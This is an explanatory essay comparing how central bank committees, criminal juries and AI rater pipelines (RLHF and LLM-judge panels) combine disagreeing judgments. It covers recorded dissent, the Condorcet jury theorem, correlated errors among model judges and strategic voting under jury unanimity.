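# Committee votes, recorded dissent and jury unanimity compared with averaging disagreement among AI raters

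## From many judgments to one decision: committees, juries and AI raters

An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns several people's judgments into one result. Elections use such rules, and so do smaller bodies, though their rules differ widely. A central bank's interest-rate committee takes a majority vote and publishes who voted against. Many criminal juries must be unanimous to convict. Companies that train AI models collect judgments from pools of raters (people, or sometimes other models, who label or compare outputs) and usually combine differing judgments into a single label or score.

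The choice of rule affects accountability, meaning whether anyone can ask an identifiable person to explain and answer for a judgment. It also determines what happens to a minority judgment, one that differs from the group's result. Such a judgment may block the result, shift it, lose but stay on the record, or disappear.

### Rate-setting committees

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee sets the benchmark interest rate for the United Kingdom. Under the *Bank of England Act 1998* it has nine members: the Governor, three Deputy Governors, the Bank's Chief Economist, and four people whom the Chancellor of the Exchequer, the finance minister, appoints after checking that they have relevant knowledge or experience. *Schedule 3 Monetary Policy Committee* (1998), part of the same Act, requires at least six members to attend and everyone present to vote on where the rate should be, and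 it gives the chair a second, casting vote if they tie. The Bank of England's *Minutes of the MPC Meeting held on 4 and 5 February 1998* (1998) name four members who voted to leave the rate unchanged and four who voted to raise it at once. The Governor's casting vote kept the rate where it was.

On 5 November 2026 the committee voted eight to one to raise the rate to 4%, according to Xinhua's *Bank of England raises benchmark interest rate to 4 pct* (2026). Catherine Mann dissented because she wanted 4.25%, as EconoTimes' *Bank of England Raises Rate to 4% in 8-1 Vote* (2026) reported. Averaging the members' preferred rates would have given about 4.03%, but under majority voting Mann's vote did not move the rate. Her vote is still public, because a separate section of the Act requires the Bank to publish minutes that record the voting preferences of the members who took part.

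The voting rule determines what the group does, while the section on minutes determines what outsiders can later learn about who wanted what. If Parliament repealed only the section on minutes, the rate would still be 4%, but the Bank could keep Mann's vote secret. Publishing votes doesn't directly give a minority more power over the decision, though members may vote differently if they know their votes will be published.

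Rules for recording also vary in how much they require. The British Act requires a record of votes but not of reasons. The equivalent body in the United States is the Federal Open Market Committee. According to the Federal Reserve's *About the FOMC*, its twelve members are the seven governors of the Federal Reserve, the president of the New York Reserve Bank and four of the other eleven Reserve Bank presidents, who serve one-year terms in rotation. The American statute, as published on govinfo, requires a record of the votes and the reasons underlying the action. In practice the Fed goes a little further. According to its *Minutes of Federal Open Market Committee Meetings*, the minutes name the members who dissent, summarise their reasons, and note the range of views when members voted the same way for different reasons.

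A recorded dissent is a vote against the decision that is published with the dissenter's name and often their reasons. Morningstar's *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement* (2026) contains two examples. The Fed's committee voted 10–2 on 28 October 2026 to hold its target range for interest rates at 3.75 to 4%, and the statement named Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack as the dissenters, who would have preferred a quarter-point rise.

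Even a full list of votes is a coarse summary of what a committee thinks. All nine members in London favoured higher rates in November, but Danske Bank's *Bank of England* (2026) noted that their individual statements differed on what should come next.

### Trial juries

A trial jury is usually twelve people with no special training who hear the evidence and decide whether the accused is guilty. Each juror gives a view on that question, and the group returns one verdict.

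In United States federal criminal courts, one dissenting juror prevents a verdict. Rule 31 in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure* requires the verdict to be unanimous and returned to a judge in open court. Acquittals also require unanimity, so a lone juror who believes the defendant is innocent can stop a conviction but cannot secure an acquittal. A jury that cannot reach the required agreement is a hung jury. The judge must then declare a mistrial or encourage the jurors to keep trying, according to *On the Subject of Partial Verdicts* (2016), which adds that mistrials can be costly for courts and lawyers. When a trial has several defendants, the jury may return a verdict on those about whom it has agreed.

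England and Wales allow juries to reach a verdict by supermajority, meaning more than a bare majority. Under the *Juries Act 1974*, ten jurors must agree on a jury of eleven or twelve, and nine on a jury of ten, so it takes at least three dissenters to block a verdict on a full jury of twelve. The Crown Court, which uses juries to try criminal cases, may accept a supermajority verdict only after the jurors have deliberated for at least two hours, or longer if a complex case needs it.

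Juries record much less about their disagreements than central banks do. When an English jury convicts by a majority, the foreman must state in open court how many jurors agreed and how many dissented. The Act does not require the jurors' names, and for an acquittal it does not require the numbers either. The committee notes in Justia's *2013 US Code* (2013) explain that American federal courts must poll jurors one by one if a party requests a poll or the judge orders one, so that each juror has to affirm the verdict personally. None of these provisions requires jurors to give reasons.

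As one committee member, Mann could not stop or enlarge the November rise, but Mann's position is public. A single federal juror, by contrast, can stop a conviction, and the public may never find out why.

### Raters who train AI models

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. A model with only this training tends to reproduce whatever patterns the text contained, including harmful ones, so developers train it further on human judgments. The dominant method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto sets out its simplest form in four steps in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026):

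1. Raters look at several possible outputs of the model and rank them by some criterion, for instance which is less harmful.
2. If more than one rater judged the same outputs, the developers combine the answers, perhaps by majority vote.
3. The developers use the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that gives any output a single score.
4. They adjust the original model so that it becomes more likely to produce outputs with high scores.

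Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons. Others use a language model to do the ranking, which is cheaper than paying people.

Reward models are trained on preference data, which records which of two or more outputs raters chose, though the raters may have expressed more than that. Nathan Lambert, who teaches a course on these methods, writes in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* that raters for early versions of Anthropic's Claude marked their preference on an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, while other interfaces have five points and allow one. Almost all developers then reduce each comparison to a chosen output and a rejected one before training, so a rater who found two replies nearly equal and a rater who thought one of them dangerous can contribute identical records. The reward model loses more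 detail because it combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and the rater's own taste into one number.

A committee sets one month's interest rate, and a jury decides one case. A reward model, by contrast, scores outputs that no rater saw, and those scores shape how the finished model answers everyone who uses it. Merging one disagreement among raters can therefore affect many later cases.

None of the four steps requires a record of which rater chose what. A developer may well keep one, but outsiders seldom see it. Lambert calls the collection and processing of preference data the most opaque part of this stage of training. Developers normally keep their instructions to raters private. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT, a 2022 model, but later deleted them. Very few openly released models come with their human preference data and an account of how the developers collected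 it.

### What a rater is there to do

Whether losing a rater's disagreement matters depends on why the rater was consulted. Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters, which developers rarely state explicitly.

In the extension role, raters are meant to answer as the designers would, because the designers have opinions about good replies but no time to judge every case. If the designers think a rater got something wrong, they have no reason to let the rater's answer stand. Coyne reads the InstructGPT project this way. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and when hiring raters, they tended to reject candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

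In the evidence role, raters know something that designers do not. It may be a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or a community's view, such as whether people would find an expression offensive. Designers who ignore this evidence act irrationally, like someone who ignores a good witness. Coyne's main example is early work at Anthropic, where researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by how often they agreed.

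In the authority role, raters settle a question because of who they are. They represent the public as a sort of "mini-legislature", and their decision gives developers a reason to act whether or not it is correct by some outside standard. Coyne accepts that a lone rater has no such authority. A group might have it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the developers agree to defer to them.

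One can object that raters can hardly have authority over developers who hire them, write the questions and choose the aggregation rule. Coyne replies that governments also create agencies and then let them decide independently. The reply works in principle, and the Monetary Policy Committee is a fair example. But a statute gives that committee its responsibilities, while raters have only the developer's consent, which Coyne concedes is seldom explicit.

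A jury can be both a source of evidence and an authority. Coyne borrows this example from the philosopher David Estlund, who holds that people have reason to comply with a jury's verdict both because juries track the truth and because their members are randomly selected.

Suppose ten raters judge whether a chatbot's advice on fasting is harmful. Seven say no and three say yes. The developers could store a hard label, which is a single verdict per item (here, "not harmful"), or a soft label, which is the share of raters who gave each answer (here, 0.3 for "harmful").

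If the raters are extending the designers' judgment, there is an answer the designers would give, and whoever departs from it has made an error. The disagreement is noise and the hard label loses little. (The designers might side with the three, in which case the majority was the noise.)

If the raters are giving evidence about a medical fact, some of them are again mistaken, and Condorcet's jury theorem gives some support for going with the majority. Coyne adds a caution from standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a particular situation often see harms that outsiders miss. If the three are the only raters who have had an eating disorder, outvoting them seems a poor use of the evidence.

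If the developers want to know what the community thinks, the finding is that people are split, with three in ten considering the reply harmful. Labeling the reply only as "not harmful" misreports that finding.

Under the authority role, nobody has to be mistaken, but the group still has to decide. Majority rule is the default, and Coyne notes that it is often thought to bind the losers too, particularly when they have other chances to be in the majority. A group that loses on every item has less reason to go along. Coyne leaves the question of which kind of label is right here to further moral argument. That seems correct, because knowing that the three are not in error does not settle how much their votes should count.

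Developers run into problems when they mix the roles without noticing. If they recruit a varied pool of raters to learn about different harms and then average the answers, they lose the differences they were looking for. Vague instructions cause a related problem. InstructGPT's raters had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne argues that a rater could not tell whether to judge this by company policy, community standards or their own views. Some apparent disagreement about replies may therefore be disagreement about the task. Coyne suggests that this partly explains why raters so often disagree, but the paper has no measurements to show it, and Coyne wants researchers to test how instructions affect raters.

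The raters' role also affects who is responsible. Under extension, the developers keep all the responsibility. Under the other two roles, the raters take on some of it, because the developers then have grounds not to interfere. A company that claims to defer to its raters while quietly overruling them can appear to have passed on responsibility that it still holds.

### Four questions to ask of any rule

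The same four questions apply to a committee, a jury and a rating pipeline:

- Can an outsider trace each vote to a person? For Mann, Cook and Hammack the answer is yes. For two dissenters on an English jury, the foreman's count gives no names.
- Do the voters give reasons? A vote without reasons shows where someone stood and leaves little to question them about.
- Can a minority block or change the result? This concerns the rule for deciding, while the other questions concern the rule for recording. Blocking and changing also differ. One juror under a unanimity rule can block a verdict and cannot choose a different one, whereas under averaging one vote shifts the result slightly and blocks nothing.
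- Can anyone recover the disagreement later? This is separate from tracing votes to people. A soft label of 0.3 preserves the split among ten raters without identifying any of them, and a hard label does not preserve even that, unless the developer has kept the original answers.

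## Majority voting and the Condorcet jury theorem

Developers who want a hard label usually take the answer most raters gave. The best-known reason to expect that answer to be right is a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Under its assumptions, the majority vote of many mediocre judges can be more accurate than the judgment of one good judge. Real raters meet those assumptions only in part, and AI judges meet them less well than one would expect from how many there are.

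### The theorem

The Condorcet jury theorem applies to a group voting on a question with two options, one of which is correct. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* assumes that every voter has the same probability $p$ of being right, that $p$ is above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently, so knowing that one voter was wrong does not help predict whether the others were. If group sizes are kept odd to avoid ties, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its probability of being right approaches 1.

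For an odd number $n$ of voters, the probability that the majority is right is

$$P = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $k$ voters are right, and the sum covers every $k$ large enough to be a majority. With three voters who are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.784. Larger groups do better, unless the voters are worse than a coin toss:

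| Voters | Majority right if p = 0.7 | Majority right if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.352 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.317 |
| 11 | 0.922 | 0.247 |

Adding two voters to an odd-sized group changes the result only if the group was divided by a single vote and both new voters side with the minority. The new pair is $p/(1-p)$ times as likely to correct a wrong majority as to overturn a correct one. At $p$ = 0.7 that ratio is 7/3, so each extra pair makes the group more likely to be right, while at $p$ = 0.4 it is 2/3 and each extra pair makes the group less likely to be right. When $p$ is more than half, the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 as the group grows, because the share of correct votes settles near $p$ by the law of large numbers.

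The formula gives a majority's reliability before the votes are counted, and the margin gives further information afterwards. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that a majority of 14 independent advisers, each right 70% of the time, is right with probability 0.938, but only 0.845 if the vote is 8–6. Suppose the ten raters who split seven to three over a chatbot's advice on fasting had instead been judging a plain fact, independently and with 70% accuracy. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the majority would be right with probability 0.967. Had all ten agreed, the probability would be 0.9998, but the hard label would be the same.

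Some dissent is normal even among excellent judges. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet Sasahara and colleagues find that at least two advisers vote on each side in about 61% of votes. Scattered dissent alone therefore gives a developer no reason to think the raters are careless.

### Voters of unequal competence

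Raters differ in skill, and then one vote each is no longer the most accurate rule. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, set out the solution that Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush found in 1982. If the voters are independent, the two options are equally likely at the start and everyone's competence is known, the best rule gives each voter the weight

$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

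and chooses the option with more total weight. The reason is that a vote from someone with competence $p$ multiplies the odds in favour of that person's answer by $p/(1-p)$. Independent votes multiply together, and logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum.

*Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) notes that a voter who tosses a coin has a weight of zero. A voter who is right less than half the time has a negative weight, so the best use of that vote is to count it for the other side. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) describes negative weights as mathematically optimal but potentially problematic in real life. That description seems too mild if the voters are citizens, since their votes would count for the side they opposed.

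That work's example combines two experts who are each right 90% of the time with three voters who are each right 60% of the time. A simple majority is right with probability 0.877, which is better than the average voter but worse than either expert alone. Optimal weights raise the figure to 0.927. Under these weights, the experts decide the outcome when they agree, and a majority of the other three decides it when they don't. Each expert's vote has about 5.4 times the weight of a 60% voter's.

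This looks like a strong argument against giving every rater in a mixed pool an equal vote, but a developer would have to learn each rater's $p$ to weight the votes. Berend and Kontorovich show that if competence has to be estimated from test questions, no single rule is best for every possible set of voters. Putting the test scores straight into the formula also gives infinite weight to anyone who answered every question correctly. For short tests, they analyse a cruder weight, the score minus one half, which is safer but cannot take full advantage of a single outstanding expert.

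Test questions also need an answer key. If the key is the majority answer, raters who often disagree with the majority will score badly and be given less weight, even if they disagree because the others keep missing something. Estimating competence requires a record of who gave which answer, so it can't be done from labels that have already been merged.

Estlund argues for equal votes even though some people judge better than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his reasons are that nobody can identify the better judges beyond reasonable doubt, and that people excluded from a decision could rightly object to being ruled by the rest. This argument is much stronger for citizens than for people labelling medical facts, where a wrong label may hurt a patient and few raters would claim a right to an equal say.

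### More options, insincere votes and unequal costs

The restriction to two options matters least, because the political theorists Christian List and Robert Goodin extended the result to votes among several options, where the most popular one wins. Each voter then doesn't need to be right more than half the time, as long as they are more likely to vote for the correct option than for any single wrong one.

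The theorem also assumes that people vote for the answer they believe, but Duggan and Martinelli (1998), in *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, and others have shown that jurors can have reason not to.

A third problem is that $P$ counts convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one as equal errors. When one is worse than the other, a majority is not always the best threshold, even without correlation. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a piece of code works or whether evidence supports a claim. They then varied the weight given to a wrong approval relative to a wrong rejection. Choosing the number of votes needed for approval to suit those weights, instead of always using a bare majority, cut the average loss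 from 60.25 to 52.50 on their scale. Also allowing for correlated errors cut it to 50.77.

### When voters make the same mistakes

Independence is the assumption that fails most often. It requires voters' errors to be statistically unrelated, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes from voters not influencing one another. A secret ballot therefore does not guarantee it. Jurors who never speak to each other still hear the same lying witness. Similarly, raters working separately read the same instructions and the same two replies, so a persuasive falsehood in one reply may fool most of the raters.

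Suppose that on 90% of questions the evidence is sound and each rater is right with probability 0.75, while on the other 10% it is misleading and each rater is right with probability 0.25. Each rater is then right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority of three such raters would be right with probability 0.784 and a majority of eleven with probability 0.922. Because they share the same evidence, the probabilities are 0.775 and 0.873, and they can't exceed 0.9 however many raters vote. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a theorem of this kind, in which larger groups do better but can be no more reliable than the evidence they share.

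On the misleading questions, extra raters make the result worse. A majority of eleven is right about 3% of the time, so the few dissenters are nearly always right, and a majority label discards their answers.

Correlation can also make a group's majority vote less accurate than a single member. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) raises this danger for safety claims that rest on votes by several AI models. If each rater is right 90% of the time on three-fifths of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest, each again averages 70%, but the majority vote of a very large group would be right only 60% of the time.

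A common summary of the loss is the effective number of voters. If the errors of $n$ voters have an average correlation of $r$ between pairs, the number of independent voters who would give an equally steady vote share is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

The formula comes from comparing the variance of the share of correct votes with and without correlation. When voters are independent, this variance shrinks as their number grows. Correlated votes vary together, which multiplies the variance by $1+(n-1)r$. Nine judges with $r$ = 0.5 therefore provide as much information as 9/5, or 1.8, independent judges. As $n$ grows, the effective number approaches $1/r$, so at this correlation even a thousand judges would count for no more than two. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) had already shown that a set of dependent estimates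 is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

The effective number is only a rough guide to how often a majority will be right. In the example with 10% misleading questions, $r$ is about 0.11 and eleven raters count as 5.3 independent ones. Their majority is right with probability 0.873, somewhat better than the 0.837 for five independent raters. The single average also doesn't show that the majority's errors are concentrated in the misleading questions.

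### Correlated errors among AI judges

Developers and researchers who use language models as raters sometimes have several of them vote, hoping that models from different companies make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how often models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. They compared 71 models on 14,042 questions and looked only at cases where both models in a pair were wrong. On average, the two models picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if wrong answers were random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for company and design. Choosing the best available models for a panel may therefore mean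 choosing models that tend to make the same mistakes.

Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever both models gave it.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between errors in a panel of nine models from seven families. The models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair also had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a model as wrong if its answer differed from the most common human label. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Their majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs. When Kohli simulated judges with the same individual weaknesses, on items of the same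 difficulty, but had them vote independently, their majority was right about 94% of the time.

When all nine judges gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% for independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation to 0.456. Excluding one unstable method, more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, including weighting judges by accuracy, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and an equivalent panel of independent judges.

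Disagreement among people doesn't fully explain this result. Many of the "errors" may not have been errors, because at least 80% of people agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 pairs, and on the rest a model could count as wrong for siding with a large human minority. But even on those 179 easier pairs, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. They were equivalent to 1.99 on a separate test in which judges chose the better of two replies and the right choice was fixed in advance.

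Kohli also estimates that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent labels, about twice the estimate for the nine models. That comparison is weaker because Kohli simulated the people by drawing labels at random from the pool for each item. This method cannot detect a habit that a particular group of raters shares across many items.

Larger panels barely help. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models on the three collections of sentences that Kohli had used and found between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. The spread of the 32 answers matched the spread of human answers about as well as the answers of 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn people did. A soft label computed from a large panel of models is therefore a poor substitute for one computed from even a handful of people.

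Sampling one model repeatedly is even worse. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found error correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 among repeated votes from Qwen3 models, and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 judge had an accuracy of 0.463 with one vote, 0.475 with three and 0.482 with five. A model of voting that included the measured correlation predicted the juries' accuracy to within two percentage points, while one that assumed independent errors was off by a median of eight or nine.

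Panels can still be useful. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops, had an average error correlation of 0.36 and were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every member. In Kohli's tests, the best single judge matched or outperformed the panel, but a developer would need known answers to identify that judge.

The gains from majority voting can be small, however. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combined three versions of one model to classify speakers at city council meetings. The individual versions were right 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. The paper describes this as consistent with Condorcet's prediction under weak correlation, but three independent classifiers of that quality would have reached about 94%, so the correlation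 is very unlikely to have been weak.

Mixing model families helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE* the correlation was 0.53 between judges of the same family and 0.34 between families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. It seems better to measure which judges err together than to go by which company made them. Li and colleagues did this for panels of five and seven. Starting from the most accurate models, they replaced at most two strong but redundant members with models that ranked 15th or lower on their own. This made the panels more diverse and 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate.

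Adding judges also reduces errors only up to a limit. For the models in their study, Li and Hai estimate that if each judge were right 80% of the time, a vote among an unlimited number of judges would still leave between 21% and 90% of a single judge's errors, depending on the correlation between judges.

### Questions with no correct answer

The results above depend on $p$, the probability that a voter gives the correct answer. If ten raters say which of two poems they prefer, there may be no correct answer. In that case $p$ is undefined and the theorem does not apply. Adding raters will still improve the estimate of how people are divided, but it will not make the majority more likely to be right.

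The theorem can still apply to some questions of value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a jury theorem needs a standard of correctness independent of the vote, and a society's existing norms could supply one. "Would most people in this country find the joke offensive?" has a correct answer even if "Is the joke offensive?" does not. If the instructions don't make clear which of these questions raters are answering, it is also unclear whether the theorem applies.

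Related theorems cover voters who each judge only what is good for themselves. Under similar assumptions, majority voting tends to find the option that benefits most people, but it ignores how much each person stands to gain or lose. If seven users each gain one unit from a blunt reply and three each lose five, the majority will choose the blunt reply, although the total losses are more than twice the total gains. Raters with different vulnerabilities may be in this position, and a panel's vote would not show it.

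A majority on a question of value therefore needs another justification, and the usual one is fairness. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that, for two options, simple majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions. It gives a result for every possible set of votes (counting a tie as a result), treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds to changes of mind, so that one voter switching sides breaks a tie. A rule that keeps the status quo unless two-thirds want change fails the third condition, because it favours one option. The fairness argument does not require either side to be right, and the losers can accept the result because their votes counted as much as anyone's.

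The two justifications conflict over how to weight votes. Better judges should get more weight if the aim is accuracy, but May's second condition rules that out. A developer who weights raters by skill on a question of taste cannot defend the outcome as the fair result of an equal vote, and has not shown that it is more accurate.

A voting rule that is fair to raters can also be unfair to the people the model will affect. If a company hires seven raters from one community and three from another, giving each rater an equal vote may treat the two communities very unequally. Coyne suggests that where a majority and a minority group have very different preferences, developers may need to weight votes by group, whether the raters serve as evidence or as an authority. The case for weighting depends on whom the raters are supposed to represent.

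The fairness argument is strongest when a group must make a single decision. A central bank has to set one rate, so Catherine Mann's colleagues could outvote her in November without treating her unfairly. A developer training a model may not need to settle every disagreement between raters. Even when only one answer can be used, fairness justifies acting on the majority's vote but not discarding the other votes.

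## Unanimity and supermajority rules when jurors vote strategically

Many criminal courts require more than a bare majority to convict, because convicting an innocent person seems much worse than acquitting a guilty one. The usual argument that unanimity protects the innocent assumes that jurors make errors independently and vote as they see the case. Suppose each of six jurors is right 70% of the time, so an innocent defendant looks guilty to each with probability 0.3. All six then wrongly vote guilty with probability 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%. A rule requiring only four of the six votes would convict about 7% of innocent defendants.

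This protection also means acquitting more of the guilty, even if everyone votes as they see the case. Six such jurors all recognise a guilty defendant only 12% of the time, so unanimity acquits 88% of the guilty, compared with 26% under the four-vote rule. In *Convicting the Innocent* (1998), Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that jurors who understand the unanimity rule have reason not to vote as they see the case, and that much of the protection then disappears.

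### Why a doubtful juror might vote guilty

Under majority rule, a juror's vote changes the verdict only when the others are evenly split, which reveals little about the defendant. But under unanimity, it does so only when everyone else has voted guilty. In Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2007), Feddersen explains that a juror who believes the defendant is innocent may then reason that the others know something, and defer to them by voting guilty.

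In the model, half of all defendants are guilty, each juror forms a private impression that is right with probability $p$, and the jury convicts only if every juror votes to convict. Jurors want to convict when the probability of guilt exceeds $q$, their threshold of reasonable doubt. A threshold of 0.5 means they consider convicting an innocent defendant and acquitting a guilty one equally bad.

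Take $p$ = 0.7, $q$ = 0.5 and six jurors, and suppose at first that everyone votes honestly. If the defendant looks innocent to one juror, that juror's vote is decisive only when the defendant looks guilty to the other five. One of those five impressions cancels the juror's own, and the remaining four multiply the odds of guilt by (7/3)⁴, or about 30. The defendant is then guilty with probability 0.97, so the juror should vote guilty.

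If every doubter did this, however, guilty votes would reveal nothing, and a doubter would be left with only a private impression of innocence. The equilibrium, a situation in which no juror gains by changing strategy alone, lies in between. Jurors who see guilt always vote guilty, and doubters do so with some probability $\sigma$. A juror then votes guilty with probability $a$ if the defendant is innocent and $b$ if the defendant is guilty:

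$$a = (1-p) + p\sigma, \qquad b = p + (1-p)\sigma$$

Doubters will mix their votes only if they are indifferent when decisive. That happens when the odds of guilt, given their own impression and $n-1$ guilty votes, exactly match the threshold:

$$\frac{1-p}{p}\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{n-1} = \frac{q}{1-q}$$

Solving for $\sigma$ gives Feddersen and Pesendorfer's formula, which applies when the answer lies between 0 and 1:

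$$\sigma = \frac{rp-(1-p)}{p-r(1-p)}, \qquad r = \left(\frac{(1-q)(1-p)}{qp}\right)^{1/(n-1)}$$

In the example, $r$ is (3/7)^(1/5), or 0.844, which makes $\sigma$ about 0.65. Each juror votes to convict an innocent defendant with probability 0.756, and all six do so about 19% of the time. The same formula gives the results for other jury sizes:

| Jurors | Doubters voting guilty | Innocent convicted: honest voting | Innocent convicted: strategic voting | Guilty acquitted: honest voting | Guilty acquitted: strategic voting |
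|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 2.7% | 14.1% | 65.7% | 49.9% |
| 6 | 65% | 0.07% | 18.6% | 88.2% | 48.5% |
| 12 | 82% | 0.00005% | 20.7% | 98.6% | 47.8% |

Enlarging the jury makes wrongful convictions more common here, because jurors who doubt the defendant's guilt compensate by voting guilty more often. The rate approaches 23% for very large juries.

Strategic voting under unanimity is reasonable for jurors who consider both errors equally bad. With six jurors, it lowers the overall error rate from 44% under honest voting to 34%. The problem is the unanimity rule. If four votes are enough to convict, a juror who doubts the defendant's guilt and whose vote is decisive knows that three others voted guilty and two did not. Counting the juror's own doubt, the evidence is balanced, so honest voting is an equilibrium. Honest voting under this rule convicts 7% of the innocent and acquits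 26% of the guilty, and both rates are lower than those from strategic voting under unanimity.

The 19% figure depends heavily on the threshold, and few people would convict someone who is 51% likely to be guilty. With $q$ = 0.9, doubters on a six-person jury vote guilty only 15% of the time under unanimity, and the jury convicts 0.4% of innocent defendants. If five votes are enough to convict, honest voting is an equilibrium at this threshold, and the jury convicts 1.1% of innocent defendants. Unanimity convicts fewer innocent defendants in this case, but it acquits 83% of guilty ones, compared with 58% under the five-vote rule. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's general result against unanimity concerns large juries, where errors shrink towards zero under other rules but not under unanimity.

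### Mistrials and talk before the vote

Unlike the juries in this model, a jury in a serious criminal case in 49 US states must be unanimous to acquit as well as to convict, and otherwise it hangs (Povilonis, 2026). Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) added the possibility of a mistrial to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model and, separately, let jurors communicate before voting. Either change makes honest voting an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule.

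Mistrials matter because they give each juror a second way to change the outcome. If the other five all vote not guilty, a guilty vote turns an almost certainly correct acquittal into a mistrial. In the example with $p$ = 0.7 and $q$ = 0.5, if a doubter's colleagues vote honestly, all five vote guilty 5% of the time and all five vote not guilty 12% of the time. Voting guilty therefore causes more mistrials than it prevents. Even if mistrials do almost no harm, the doubter has no reason to vote guilty, since a fresh jury is better than a conviction with a 3% chance of being wrong. Honest voting is the doubter's best choice here however bad a mistrial is, provided it is equally bad whether the defendant is guilty or innocent.

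Mistrials restore the incentive to vote honestly, but six jurors of this quality who did not deliberate would be nearly useless to a court. Only 12% of these honest juries would reach a verdict on their first vote, and the other 88% would hang. The verdicts they did reach would be wrong only 0.6% of the time.

Communication is the more practical remedy. Suppose jurors hold a straw poll, a non-binding vote before the real one, and everyone reports their impression honestly. All six then know how many of them had an impression of guilt. If they have the same threshold, they also agree on the verdict, and each can vote for it without guessing what the others know. Nobody gains by lying in the poll, because a lie can only lead the group to a verdict the liar does not want.

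That argument fails when jurors know that their thresholds differ enough. Thordal-Le Quement and Yokeeswaran restate Coughlan's condition for this in *Subgroup deliberation and voting*. Honest talk followed by honest voting is not an equilibrium if some pooled evidence would make one juror want to convict and another want to acquit. The differences need not be large. With six jurors and $p$ = 0.7, four impressions of guilt put the probability of guilt at 84%, and five put it at 97%. A juror with a threshold of 0.8 will convict on four impressions, while one with a threshold of 0.9 needs five. If four of the others saw guilt, a juror who saw innocence but has the lower threshold wants a conviction and can get it by falsely reporting a fifth impression of guilt. The more cautious jurors, expecting this, should discount that juror's report.

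Later theorists found ways around the problem, though mostly for other rules. As Thordal-Le Quement and Yokeeswaran recount, David Austen-Smith and Feddersen showed that jurors who differ substantially can still talk honestly if they are unsure of one another's thresholds, but not under unanimity. Dino Gerardi and Leeat Yariv showed that if jurors can communicate without limits, every rule short of unanimity allows the same set of outcomes. Thordal-Le Quement and Yokeeswaran studied juries under unanimity in which like-minded members confer only with each other before voting. This can make some jurors better off than voting in silence would, without making any worse off. It also did better than a straw poll of the whole jury, although that comparison covers only a few simple strategies.

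Feddersen told Kellogg Insight that the model behind the original result describes incentives, not how people actually reason, and that it is not a case for abolishing unanimous verdicts. He also pointed out that if jurors shared all their private information, the voting rule would not matter.

### What people did in the laboratory

Researchers can't easily observe whether jurors in court vote strategically, because they don't know each juror's private impression. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) set up juries in which they knew these impressions. The juries had three or six members, decided by majority or unanimity, and voted either immediately or after a straw poll.

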